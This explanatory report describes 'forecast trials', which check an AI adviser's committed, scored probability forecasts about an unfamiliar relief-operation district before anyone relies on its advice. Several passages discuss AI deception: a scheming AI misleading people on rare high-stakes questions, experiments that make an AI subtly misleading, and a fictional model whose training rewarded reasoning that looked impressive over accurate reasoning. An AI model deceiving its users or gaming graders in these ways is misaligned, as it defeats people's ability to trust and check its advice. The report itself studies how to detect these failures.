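# Asking an AI adviser for checkable predictions about a new setting before relying on its advice

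## What does a forecast trial consist of, and what is it meant to find out?

A forecast trial checks whether an AI adviser understands an unfamiliar situation before anyone relies on its advice there. An AI adviser is a system that recommends actions, and people decide whether to take them. In a forecast trial, those people first ask the adviser for the probabilities that specific events will happen within a few weeks. They store the answers where nobody can change them, wait to see what happens, and score the answers against what a poorly informed guesser would have said. The procedure borrows from weather forecasting, the economics of expert judgement and AI testing. It has no settled name, so this report calls it a "forecast trial" for convenience.

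Suppose a relief agency has used an AI adviser in one region for two years to recommend where to store food, tarpaulins and water-treatment tablets before the rains. The staff came to trust it because the supplies usually turned out to be close to the people who needed them. The agency now plans to work in a district where neither it nor the adviser has any record. The rains there begin in June and peak in August, and the agency must sign its depot leases by 1 July. The adviser recommends putting most of the stock in a riverside market town and the rest in a hill village. The district is a new setting for the adviser, meaning a place, organisation, population or period in which people will use its advice and for which it has no record.

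The adviser's world model is whatever in it generates its expectations about the district and about what a depot in the town would change. It need not be a readable map or database. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) uses the term for a mathematical stand-in that tracks how a system behaves, whatever its internal workings. The paper calls a system "grounded" in an environment if the effects it expects from each possible decision match the effects that follow there. Two good years suggest that the adviser is at least roughly grounded in the old region.

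Their medical example shows how little an AI system's past choices may reveal about what it will do in a new setting. The system chooses between two treatments for a disease, and blood pressure also affects the outcome. Two different world models can agree exactly on what each treatment does for the original patients. The new patients also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. The example's definitions imply that the first treatment succeeds for 20% of these patients and the second for 80% under one world model, while under the other the figures are 80% and 40%. An observer who has seen only the system's past choices cannot tell which model it has, or which treatment it will now prefer. Asking how likely the first treatment is to succeed in a patient taking the blood pressure drug could distinguish the two models. A candid system would answer either 20% or 80%, and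 the results from a dozen or so patients would usually show whether it was right.

### Running the trial

The agency's staff begin by listing what the recommendation assumes. The market town is a good site only if loaded trucks can leave it once the rain starts, if families who flee low-lying farms head for the town rather than the hills, and if local traders keep selling grain. The adviser can help write this list, but staff and local partners should add to it, because an adviser that misreads the district may well leave out the assumption it has wrong.

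They then turn each assumption into a question with a definite answer. "Will the roads office record the bridge road as closed to loaded trucks on any day from 1 to 21 June?" is better than "Will the road be usable?", because two people can look at the same muddy road and disagree about whether it is usable. Resolving a question means settling it as true or false by a rule fixed in advance, which here is to check the office's log. The new question always loses some of the original meaning. If the log omits short closures, for example, the question could resolve as false even though the road was closed. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026), a set of proposals from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, includes a forecasting tool that would try several wordings of a user's question and explain how the answers might differ from what the user had in mind.

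For every question the adviser gives a probability, which is its forecast, and the staff record it with the date. Beside it they record a baseline, the probability that someone without special understanding of the district would give. If the bridge road closed in three of the last ten Junes, the baseline for a closure is 30%. Where no such history exists, a market price or a panel of outsiders can supply the number. Four of the agency's questions might look like this (all the figures are invented):

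| What the advice assumes | Question | Baseline | Adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks can leave the town in the rain | Will the roads office record a closure of the bridge road to loaded trucks from 1 to 21 June? | 30% | 10% |
| Families head for the town | Will more newly arrived families register in the town than in the hill village by 21 June? | 50% | 80% |
| Traders go on selling grain | Will maize in the town market cost over 15% more on 21 June than on 1 June? | 25% | 15% |
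| The agency can hire transport locally | Will at least three of five named hauliers offer a truck within two days of a call on 14 June? | 50% | 75% |

Without the baseline column, a forecaster could look skilled by predicting that nothing will happen, since most roads are open on most days. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, points out that "predict no change" can do well until something changes. The paper's example is a catastrophe with a 2% chance each year, which takes 50 years on average to happen. In each year without the catastrophe, a forecaster who rules it out will score slightly better than one who correctly says 2%. A baseline does not solve this problem, but it does stop the adviser from getting credit for predicting what everybody already expected.

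On 21 June the staff resolve the questions and compare the scores. If the road did close, the adviser, which gave that a 10% chance, scores worse on that question than the baseline, which gave it 30%. With a larger set of forecasts, the staff can also check calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Events that the adviser put at 70%, for example, should happen about 70% of the time. An adviser that only repeated reliable historical averages would also be well calibrated, so good calibration doesn't show that the adviser knows the district.

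The last step is to decide whether to rely on the advice fully, partly, or not at all. Chan, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI, discusses this step for a related test, in which an AI company has to predict how its own model will perform on evaluations it has not yet run. Chan suggests that if the company predicts little better than chance, a regulator could request more evaluations, impose closer monitoring, or block the model's release until the company does well in a later round. The relief agency could take milder steps, such as leasing the town depot for a month instead of a year, keeping part of the stock on trucks, or asking the adviser a second batch of questions.

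The direction of the errors also matters. An overly optimistic forecast about the road strands supplies behind a flooded bridge, whereas an overly pessimistic one wastes some rent. Chan similarly argues that underestimating a model's dangerous capabilities may do more harm than overestimating them, but warns that penalizing one kind of error more heavily gives forecasters a reason to skew their forecasts towards the other.

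Chan also questions whether predictions are worth making when one could run more evaluations. The same doubt applies to the agency, which could send someone to watch the bridge for three weeks. That would be enough for the bridge itself. But the adviser's recommendation also depends on things nobody can observe before 1 July, such as where people will go in August. On those, the agency has to judge the adviser's expectations, and the bridge forecast is useful mainly as a sample of them.

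### Accuracy, honesty and good advice

An agency that follows advice needs the adviser to have an accurate picture of the district, to report that picture honestly, and to recommend something that serves the agency and the people it supplies. A good forecast score is direct evidence only of accuracy, and only if the adviser is honest, because the staff see the probabilities the adviser chose to report, not its world model.

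In a 2024 interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, the researcher Carl Shulman distinguished an AI's forecasting skill from its honesty. Asked what would follow if everyone could see that some AI model had an outstanding forecasting record, he said that the ability of different parties to trust the AI's honesty was potentially an "absolutely critical linchpin", and that they would have to verify it themselves or through people they trusted. Earlier, he imagined someone asking ChatGPT how to regulate the company that made it and getting an answer that happened to favour the company. More evidence of forecasting skill would not remove the suspicion that the answer was biased.

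Short-term forecasts may not be safe from deception either. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) proposes experiments in which testers make an AI as subtly misleading as they can and then see whether people who take its advice notice. It argues that if these people end up with terrible forecasts, one should assume that a scheming AI (one with hidden aims) could mislead them about medium- and long-term questions, and probably also about short-term questions in situations it can recognise as rare and important. A relief operation in an unfamiliar district might be such a situation.

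After a poor score, the agency has reason to hold back, even though it cannot tell whether the adviser misunderstood the district or concealed what it expected. A good score is some evidence that the adviser was both well informed and candid on those questions in those weeks, but it does not show whether the adviser was equally candid when it recommended the town.

Even an accurate and honest adviser can give poor advice. It may have assumed that the goal was the lowest cost per tonne when the agency cares most about the remotest families, or never have mentioned a third option, such as paying local traders to hold the stock. No question in the table would reveal either fault. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), a short and explicitly tentative note, describes what a good adviser does besides getting facts right: it offers options that the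 user has overlooked, asks whether the decision process matches the stakes, disagrees openly, and notices when it lacks context. The note compares how ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini responded to several scenarios with the answers its author had hoped for. The systems often gave detailed analysis when they could have recognised that they knew too little to help. This is one person's reading of a handful of prompts, but it describes a failing that a forecast score would not detect. Accurate forecasts can still contribute to the case for a recommendation, but how much is a harder question.

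### Cheaper ways to check advice

A trial makes the agency wait three weeks. It could instead get an answer the same day by asking the adviser to explain its recommendation, asking how confident it is, or showing the recommendation to experts.

An adviser's explanations are useful partly because people can check claims in them, such as whether a bridge was rebuilt last year. But a false account of a district can be as coherent as a true one. Forethought says of AI-written scenarios that consistency checks and expert opinion cannot fully establish whether a scenario captures real dynamics or is merely a coherent story. In *Recursive forecasting*, a post for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Arun describes a fictional case in which training makes this problem worse. A model gives superb forecasts one or two weeks ahead, but when users ask about an election three months away, it gives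 more polished reasoning and worse predictions. Its training had rewarded distant forecasts for how they looked to an immediate grader, so its reasoning was "optimized to be impressive rather than accurate". The same thing could happen wherever a grader marks answers before the outcome is known, so a few weeks of good forecasts do not guarantee good ones for August.

Asking the adviser how confident it is takes even less effort. Forethought judges that current language models are inconsistently calibrated and often fail to recognise when they are "out of distribution", that is, when a case differs from the data they learned from. A new setting is often such a case, so the adviser's stated confidence may be least reliable where the agency needs it most. A forecast is also a statement of confidence, but a forecast trial ties it to an event that can prove it wrong.

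The value of expert review depends on the expert. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) compared AI models with 346 experienced managers and three MBA-trained investors at predicting how a set of business ventures would rank. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no relation to the outcome, the human evaluators scored between 0.04 and 0.45. Several models exceeded 0.60, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.74. Neither pooled judgements nor teams of people and AI beat that model. These evaluators were general business people, and a driver who has crossed the bridge every June for twenty years is a different kind of expert, but the result still makes it hard to assume that an experienced reader can pick out bad predictions just by reading them. The agency can get more from its experts by having them answer the trial's questions too, which gives the adviser a stronger baseline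 to beat.

### Published proposals

No single paper stands out as the origin of the forecast trial, but several writers on AI and epistemics have described similar ideas. In *Project ideas*, from January 2024, Finnveden observed that trust takes a long time to build, so an institution that wants people to rely on it years from now may need to start establishing a track record now. Forethought's August 2024 essay applied this idea to AI systems, suggesting that an early epistemic record could help people evaluate an AI's trustworthiness later. Ozzie Gooen's February 2025 essay *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* called for AI systems that earn trust in their strategic judgement "through consistent, verifiable performance", and named forecasting ability as one of the stronger ways to assess that judgement.

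In *Design sketches*, which comes closest, Forethought argues that trust in such tools should ideally rest on their track record, that their hypotheses should generate testable predictions, and that the parts of a scenario that resolve could inform trust in the parts that don't. The last point is the reasoning behind the agency's three weeks of questions.

These proposals mostly concern a general record, built up over many questions and subjects. The forum post *bloomberg terminals for the rest of us* lists the usual explanations for why institutions neglect forecasting, including that a good past average means little to someone facing a single high-stakes decision. The head of the relief agency is in that position, with one district and one set of leases to sign. A forecast trial partly addresses this problem by drawing its questions from the district where the depots will stand.

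## Why is a good forecasting record elsewhere not enough?

The head of the relief agency might ask why three weeks of questions are necessary when the adviser did well in its first region. By the end of 2026, the best AI systems were forecasting public events about as accurately as the best people. If the adviser is as good as those systems, its skill might carry over to the new district, depending partly on what kinds of questions those systems have been shown to answer well.

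### How good AI forecasters are at the end of 2026

The usual human benchmark is the superforecaster, someone who has ranked among the most accurate entrants in large forecasting tournaments. ForecastBench, a continuously updated test, compares AI systems with superforecasters on two kinds of question. A program uses templates to write the "dataset questions", which are about how public statistics such as share prices or interest rates will move. The "market questions" come from prediction markets and forecasting websites.

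The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that several AI systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value for the leading system, from Cassi AI, is 0.41, which means that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. The p-values for two xAI systems are 0.16 and 0.15, and the p-value for one Google DeepMind system is 0.14. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05 before they call a difference real. A high value doesn't prove that two forecasters are equally good, because noisy data can hide a real difference, and the institute says only that parity fits the results better than AI superiority does. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the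 superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

The superforecasters in this comparison gave their answers in 2024, and the AI systems have been answering different questions since then. The institute adjusts the scores for question difficulty, but acknowledges that this extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December.

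Good Judgment disputes the claim of parity. It sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but some of its objections are sound. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, although teams beat individuals in randomised trials. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* says that about eight people answered each question on average, whereas even a basic client order gets at least 16. So the benchmark probably understates what superforecasters can do at their best. That matters less to the relief agency, which isn't choosing between its adviser and a team of 16 superforecasters.

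Other parts of the company's case soon went out of date. In April 2026 it could still call the superforecasters' lead on market questions commanding, with a Brier score of about 0.039 against 0.059 for the best AI system. (The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better.) By July, Cassi's system had overtaken them. The company also cited the forecasting website Metaculus, whose professional forecasters had beaten AI systems by a large margin in every comparison up to then. That margin almost disappeared in the next two comparisons.

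The Metaculus comparisons avoid the problem of an old human baseline, because people and machines answer the same live questions. Metaculus hides the professionals' answers so that the AI systems, or "bots", cannot copy them. It then pools the forecasts of ten professionals, pools those of the ten best bots, and scores one team against the other. A score of zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the whole series:

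| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The professionals' lead in summer 2026 was tiny compared with how much the scores varied between questions (p = 0.935), but four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. The bots also differed greatly. When Wilson pooled all 274 instead of the top ten, the score fell to −12.08.

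AI systems have done better still in open competition. The Hindustan Times reported that on 5 September 2026 they took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest that no AI had won before. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, estimated that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his system. But the people who enter the cup aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, and a four-month contest can't test forecasts over several years. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a newsletter article by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, calls recent tournament successes "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions".

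Even so, evidence from several sources now suggests that one of the top systems would give the agency a forecaster of public events that few people could beat.

### What the questions were about

The relief agency's questions, about a bridge, a grain market and five hauliers, are very different from most benchmark questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a count of 6,402 ForecastBench questions by subject and source. Of these, 3,353, or 52%, concern security and defence, and all but 133 of those come from one database of armed conflicts. The questions from that database follow a few templates, and many ask whether conflict will increase in a certain region over a certain period. Environment and energy account for 98 questions, and health and biology for 297, of which 215 come from Wikipedia.

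These counts describe the pool of questions in 2024, and they make the conflict database look more influential in today's rankings than it is. Good Judgment explains that dataset questions and market questions each contribute half of the overall score, however many there are of each. But the market questions are also skewed. Just over half of those from Polymarket, a large prediction market, are about sport, and Paleka and colleagues observe that such markets overrepresent American politics, economics and sport. Good Judgment adds that some market questions are really dataset questions, such as whether Messi will score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup.

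A narrow test can still measure a general ability. Paleka and colleagues mention ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that covers many breeds of dog. AI systems trained on it learn visual features that help them recognise other things. Paleka and colleagues find little evidence that success on forecasting benchmarks carries over in the same way, but this is a gap in the research, and the skill may still prove to be general.

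An average score can hide poor forecasts on obscure subjects. Imagine two systems that each answer 100 questions, 95 on well-documented subjects and five on obscure ones. The first system has a Brier score of 0.10 on the well-documented questions and 0.40 on the obscure ones, so it averages 0.115. The second scores 0.12 on everything. Lower scores are better, so the first system ranks higher, yet on the obscure questions it does worse than someone who always says 50%, who would score 0.25. If the agency's district is like the obscure subjects, the agency should prefer the second system despite its lower rank.

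Benchmark questions also concern events that many people write about. Two typical examples from Metaculus are how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026 and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before 15 March. Anyone forecasting these can consult company accounts, news reports, analysts' estimates and often a market price. Some AI systems rely heavily on such prices. When ForecastBench included them in its prompts, the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with them and matched the market price exactly on 26 of 122 questions, according to Good Judgment. Copying a good price is a sensible way to forecast, and Dominus (2026) calculates in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 forecasters tested on ForecastBench by August had demonstrably beaten the price it received. But there is no market price for the closure of the bridge road,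 so a system that forecasts well by copying prices would not have one to copy in the district.

Much of what matters there may not be written down. Perhaps the farmers distrust the town's traders after a quarrel over credit, or one of the five hauliers accepts every booking in June and then fails to turn up. Local people would know this, but an adviser that doesn't will probably assume whatever is usually true of similar places.

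Warren Hatch of Good Judgment, whom the company quotes in the same article, goes too far in thinking that machines are "backward looking by definition" when data are sparse and circumstances are changing. Telling the Future reports that, for one Metaculus question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from documents published by the Ethiopian election board. The article's author accepts that AI systems lack the tacit knowledge people acquire by living, but he now thinks it matters less than he once did, because a machine can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week.

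Fast research helps only when there is something to find. The agency can help by giving the adviser the roads office's log, notes from conversations with hauliers and whatever prices the traders remember. It should do this before the forecast trial, so that the adviser makes its forecasts with the same papers it will have when it gives advice. Otherwise the trial would test a less well-informed adviser than the one the agency plans to use.

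### Forecasting the progress of AI

An adviser that lacks local knowledge may forecast too high on one question and too low on the next. Errors that are all in the same direction are worse, and a good general record can hide them. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) summarises an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. The platforms' collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

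AI may be the best example of a field in which good forecasters keep erring in one direction. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. The blog counts among their failures a forecast from the summer of 2026, when they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. (The Millennium Problems are seven famous problems in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize.)

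People also seem to have underestimated how soon AI would catch up at forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in February 2026. The median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. One superforecaster predicted that the last bit of improvement would be "brutally hard for AI". Five months after publishing the survey, the institute reported that AI had likely matched the superforecasters. None of the forecasts has strictly failed, since they were about when AI would beat the superforecasters, but the gap closed much sooner than most of them implied.

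Astral Codex Ten suggests that the fault may lie in a method that works well almost everywhere else. Good forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before and adjust the figure slightly for present circumstances. Metaculus instructs its own bots to do much the same, putting extra weight on the status quo because the world mostly changes slowly. Forecasters who argue from one big idea generally do worse, but in AI they may have done better, because the big idea was that performance improves predictably as developers use more data and computing power.

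An adviser with an excellent general record has probably learned to make only small adjustments to past patterns. In most districts that caution would help. But if a new dam upstream has changed how the river floods, the last ten years of June bridge closures are a poor guide to next June, and an adviser that adjusts only slightly will be wrong about the bridge, the hauliers and the price of maize.

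Some experts see nothing wrong with the method. According to the blog, events that a good forecaster gives a 5% chance should still happen 5% of the time, and advances in AI tend to arrive together. If the general pace of progress surprises forecasters, dozens of their forecasts fail for the same reason. On this reading, forecasters made one large mistake between 2022 and 2026, and their results should return to normal.

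This is plausible, but forecasters could learn from each year's errors before making the next year's forecasts. If each new set of forecasts was as likely to be too fast as too slow, four years of errors in the same direction would happen by luck one time in eight. Such a run is some evidence of a persistent bias, but hardly conclusive. The examples may also exaggerate the problem, since people remember the breakthroughs that surprised them better than the ones that never came.

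The difference between a bad method and bad luck matters less to the relief agency than it might seem. If the adviser has misjudged something that most of its forecasts depend on, the supplies will be in the wrong place either way.

Telling the adviser to think differently may not help much either. Astral Codex Ten asked researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute what would happen if an AI forecaster were told to assume that AI will advance quickly. They replied that the forecaster would raise its estimates on all AI-related questions without really working out the implications. An adviser told that the district is unusual could likewise change its numbers without understanding the district any better.

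### Success with unfamiliar ventures

AI systems can also succeed with cases they have never seen. The contest between AI models, managers and investors in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* is a good test of this because the researchers published the forecasts before anyone knew the answers.

The researchers, from the University of Michigan and two other American universities, chose 30 technology projects that were raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter in autumn 2025. Every project launched after the models' training data ended, so no model could have memorised the result. Each model read summaries of two projects at a time and predicted which would raise more. It compared every pair in both orders, for a total of 870 comparisons.

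Gemini 2.5 Pro put about 79% of the pairs in the right order, compared with 67% for the best investor and 56% for the managers' combined ranking. Guessing would give 50%. With only 30 projects, the model's lead over the best investor falls just short of statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.063), but its lead over the managers is significant (p = 0.001).

These results are evidence that skill can carry over to new cases, but they also show that general reputation can be a poor guide to which system will do well. Anthropic's Claude models, among the strongest on most common benchmarks, ranked near the bottom among the AI models. One of Google's small Gemma models beat a version several times its size. Thirty projects are too few to separate models with similar scores, but an agency that had chosen its forecaster by general reputation could easily have chosen badly.

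The ventures were also only partly unfamiliar. The models had not seen these projects before, but they had presumably been trained on a great deal of text about American gadgets and the people who buy them. They also received a summary of about 500 words for each project, which another AI model had prepared from the campaign page and which covered the product, the team and the main risks. Nobody has written such a summary of the relief agency's district, and deciding what belongs in it is a large part of understanding the place. Finally, the models only had to rank the projects. An adviser that can rank two sites correctly may still be far too confident that the better one will stay open in August.

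### What a general record is worth

A system that forecasts public events badly, despite extensive news coverage, is unlikely to do better where it has less information. If it forecasts them well, it has shown that it can weigh evidence and use past frequencies sensibly, which is useful in any district. The agency can therefore use the general record to set its initial confidence in the system, then raise or lower that confidence according to how accurate the local forecasts are.

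How much to trust the adviser at first depends on how closely the record matches the job. Above all, the record should be the adviser's own. The bots at the top of the Metaculus tables use research tools that their developers built for forecasting, and Astral Codex Ten puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind the specialised systems. The subjects matter too, and Paleka and colleagues recommend detailed reports of performance by topic and by how far ahead the forecasts look. With such a report, the agency could check how well the adviser forecast food prices or the displacement of families a few weeks ahead, and ignore its results on unrelated subjects such as the World Cup.

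Suppose the record leaves the agency 70% confident that the adviser understands the district. For simplicity, assume the bridge road's true chance of closing is the adviser's 10% if the adviser understands the district and the baseline's 30% if it doesn't. The road is a little more likely to stay open if the adviser understands the district (90% against 70%), so if it does stay open, the agency's confidence rises to 75%. The road is three times as likely to close if the adviser doesn't understand the district, so if it closes, confidence drops to about 44%.

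An agency that started at 95% would still be 86% confident after the closure, and would probably sign the lease for the town depot anyway. The published results don't justify starting out that confident where the adviser has no record.

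## How should forecasts be committed, resolved and scored?

The adviser's forecasts about the district can change the agency's confidence only if nobody can alter or withdraw them once outcomes start coming in. Fixing them like this is called commitment, and it has to cover the questions as well as the answers.

### Fixing the questions

Besides a precise wording and a named source, such as the roads office's log, the staff need a date for reading the log, perhaps a week after 21 June so that clerks have time to enter late closures. The date matters because official records change. Paleka and colleagues mention that the energy company Enron drastically revised its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and that many databases no longer hold the original figures. A question about those earnings could have two defensible answers, depending on when someone looked them up.

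Then the staff need a rule for void questions, which nobody can settle. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had an expert check 100 questions by hand and found three that should have been void. One failed because a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection. The other two relied on sources that didn't publish the required figure. The agency can avoid this mistake by finding last year's figure in each source before it asks about this year's.

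A shutdown of the roads office is harder to guard against, because a flood that closes the bridge road might also close the office and leave no log. If the staff void the question whenever the log is missing, they discard the case where an adviser that gave a closure a 10% chance was most wrong. It would be better to name a second source in advance, such as the hauliers' delivery records, and void the question only if both are missing.

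The staff write down every question they ask and keep to that list. Otherwise someone could ask 40 questions and report the ten that went well. They should also record which version of the adviser answered and which papers it had. If the developer updates the model in mid-June, the score will apply to a system the agency is no longer using.

### Sealing the answers

The agency may not want to publish the adviser's answers straight away. Traders in the town might raise their prices if they heard that the adviser expected families to head there, and a local expert who saw the answers might copy them. But if the answers stay private, outsiders have no proof that nobody changed them later.

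A hash function lets the staff commit to the forecasts before revealing them. It is a public formula that turns any file into a short string of characters, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one digit in the file gives a completely different one. Nobody has a practical way to recover the file from its hash or to make a second file with the same hash. On 1 June the staff can put the forecasts in a file, compute its hash and email the hash to the agency's donors. On 21 June they release the file, and any donor can recompute the hash and check that it matches the one in the email.

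The file should also contain a long random string, known as a salt. A forecast in whole percentages has only 101 possible values, so without the salt, someone who knew the question could hash all 101 and see which one matched. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a public contest for AI forecasters in which each entrant hashes its probabilities together with the round number and a salt, posts the hash on a public blockchain before the deadline, and reveals the forecasts afterwards. A relief agency can email the hash to a few donors instead, since the dated emails serve the same purpose as the blockchain.

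A matching hash shows that the file is unchanged, but it doesn't rule out other sealed files. Someone could seal 1,024 files covering every possible combination of answers to ten yes-or-no questions, then reveal only the one that proved correct. So the agency should accept only one file from each adviser, with an answer to every question. ForecastBench enters 50% for any forecast that a system leaves out, and it ranks only systems that answer at least 95% of the questions.

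### Scoring a single forecast

If p is the adviser's probability and X is the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), the Brier score is (p − X)². The logarithmic score, in the version where lower is better, is −ln p if the event happened and −ln(1 − p) if it didn't.

Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it believes. For the Brier score the proof takes two lines. If q is the true probability of the event, the expected score is

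E[(p − X)²] = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term doesn't depend on the forecast, and the first is zero only when p equals q. Suppose the adviser believes the bridge road has a 10% chance of closing. If it forecasts 10%, it expects a score of 0.09. If it exaggerates its confidence and says 0%, it expects 0.10, and if it hedges and says 30%, it expects 0.13.

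Some simpler measures, such as accuracy, lack this property. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the forecaster leaned the right way. It gives a 51% forecast the same credit as a 99% forecast, so the adviser would have no reason to tell the agency how sure it was.

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most when a forecaster is confident and wrong:

| Probability given to an event that then happened | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
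|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 1.20 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.1% | 1.00 | 6.91 |
| 0% | 1.00 | infinite |

If the closure happens, the Brier score penalizes forecasts of 1% and 0.1% almost equally. The logarithmic score penalizes the 0.1% forecast much more, and it gives a forecast of 0% an infinite penalty that no other forecasts can offset. That severity makes sense if the agency would ignore a danger because the adviser gave it a very low probability. But in a small trial, one extreme forecast or one clerical error in the roads office can outweigh everything else. With only ten or so questions, the Brier score is the safer main measure, and the staff can report the logarithmic score beside it.

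The Brier score can undervalue skill at predicting rare events. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test in which half the questions are coin tosses and half concern events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin tosses averages about 0.125. Another, who knows nothing about the rare events but does somewhat better than chance on the coin tosses, averages about 0.10. The second forecaster gets the better, lower score, although the first would be far more useful to anyone worried about a bridge collapsing. If the agency's list includes a few rare disasters, the agency should look at those forecasts separately.

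### What the average score is made of

Suppose the staff add six questions to their original four, all covering 1 to 21 June. To keep the arithmetic simple, we round each of the adviser's answers to 20% or 80%, whichever is nearer. The figures and outcomes are invented.

| Question | Baseline | Adviser | Happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge road closes to loaded trucks | 30% | 20% | Yes |
| More families register in the town than in the hill village | 50% | 80% | Yes |
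| Maize price in the town rises over 15% | 25% | 20% | Yes |
| At least three of five hauliers offer a truck | 50% | 80% | No |
| Town's filling station runs out of diesel | 30% | 80% | Yes |
| At least 20 grain stalls open on 18 June | 60% | 80% | Yes |
| River ferry runs on at least 15 days | 50% | 80% | Yes |
| Clinic reports over 50 cases of diarrhoea in a week | 40% | 20% | No |
| Town's bank closes on two or more working days | 20% | 20% | No |
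| Hill village loses its phone network for a full day | 30% | 20% | No |

The adviser's average Brier score is 0.22. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split such an average into three parts. Sort the N forecasts into groups that share the same stated probability. In group k, let n be the number of forecasts, p the stated probability and o the share of events that happened, and let ō be the share that happened across all the questions. Then

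average Brier score = ō(1 − ō) + (1/N) Σ n(p − o)² − (1/N) Σ n(o − ō)²,

where each sum runs over the groups.

The first term is uncertainty, which depends only on the questions. Six of the ten events happened, so it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The second is calibration error. Of the five events that the adviser put at 20%, two (40%) happened. Of the five that it put at 80%, four happened, which matches the forecast. Only the first group, half of the forecasts, adds to the calibration error, which is 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.4)² = 0.02. The third term is discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. The two groups' rates of 40% and 80% are each 20 points from the overall 60%, so discrimination is 0.2² = 0.04. The Brier score is therefore 0.24 + 0.02 − 0.04 = 0.22.

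The adviser's forecasts separated likely events from unlikely ones, though far from perfectly, since perfect separation would have scored 0.24 for discrimination. The calibration error may be bad luck, and ten forecasts are too few to tell. If all five of the 20% events really had a 20% chance and were independent, two or more would still happen about 26% of the time.

The split between calibration and discrimination becomes more informative with more questions. Bosse and colleagues applied it to several AI models that had each forecast 1,499 questions. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini was slightly better calibrated than the larger GPT-5, with an error of 0.015 against 0.018, but GPT-5 discriminated better (0.076 against 0.067) and had the better Brier score overall.

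In an extreme case, a forecaster who knows nothing can look perfectly calibrated. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, because exactly one in 100 wins. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners and about 0.5% to each of the others. One of the five wins, which is 20% of the group rather than the forecast 10%, so this forecaster looks worse calibrated. The share of winners among the five could only be 0% or 20%, so the informed forecaster could not have looked well calibrated whatever the result.

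The full Brier score correctly ranks the informed forecaster ahead of the ignorant one, with averages of 0.0085 and 0.0099 respectively. The informed forecaster loses about 0.0005 through calibration error but gains 0.0019 through discrimination. The agency should therefore judge the adviser on the full score, especially since a strategic forecaster can exploit the weakness of calibration much further.

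### Choosing a baseline

The adviser's average of 0.22 means little without the baseline's average on the same questions, which is 0.27. The difference, about 0.05, is the adviser's skill. Because the uncertainty term is the same for both, the adviser can beat the baseline only through better calibration or discrimination.

Most of the adviser's skill in this case comes from one question, whether the filling station would run out of diesel. The adviser predicted that it would and the baseline didn't. If the diesel had lasted, the adviser would have scored worse than the baseline overall, by 0.28 to 0.23. The adviser did worse than the baseline on the bridge, the maize and the hauliers, three of the four questions that the agency chose first because the town depot depends on the answers.

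The verdict also depends on how the staff built the baseline. Where no market exists, they have several options.

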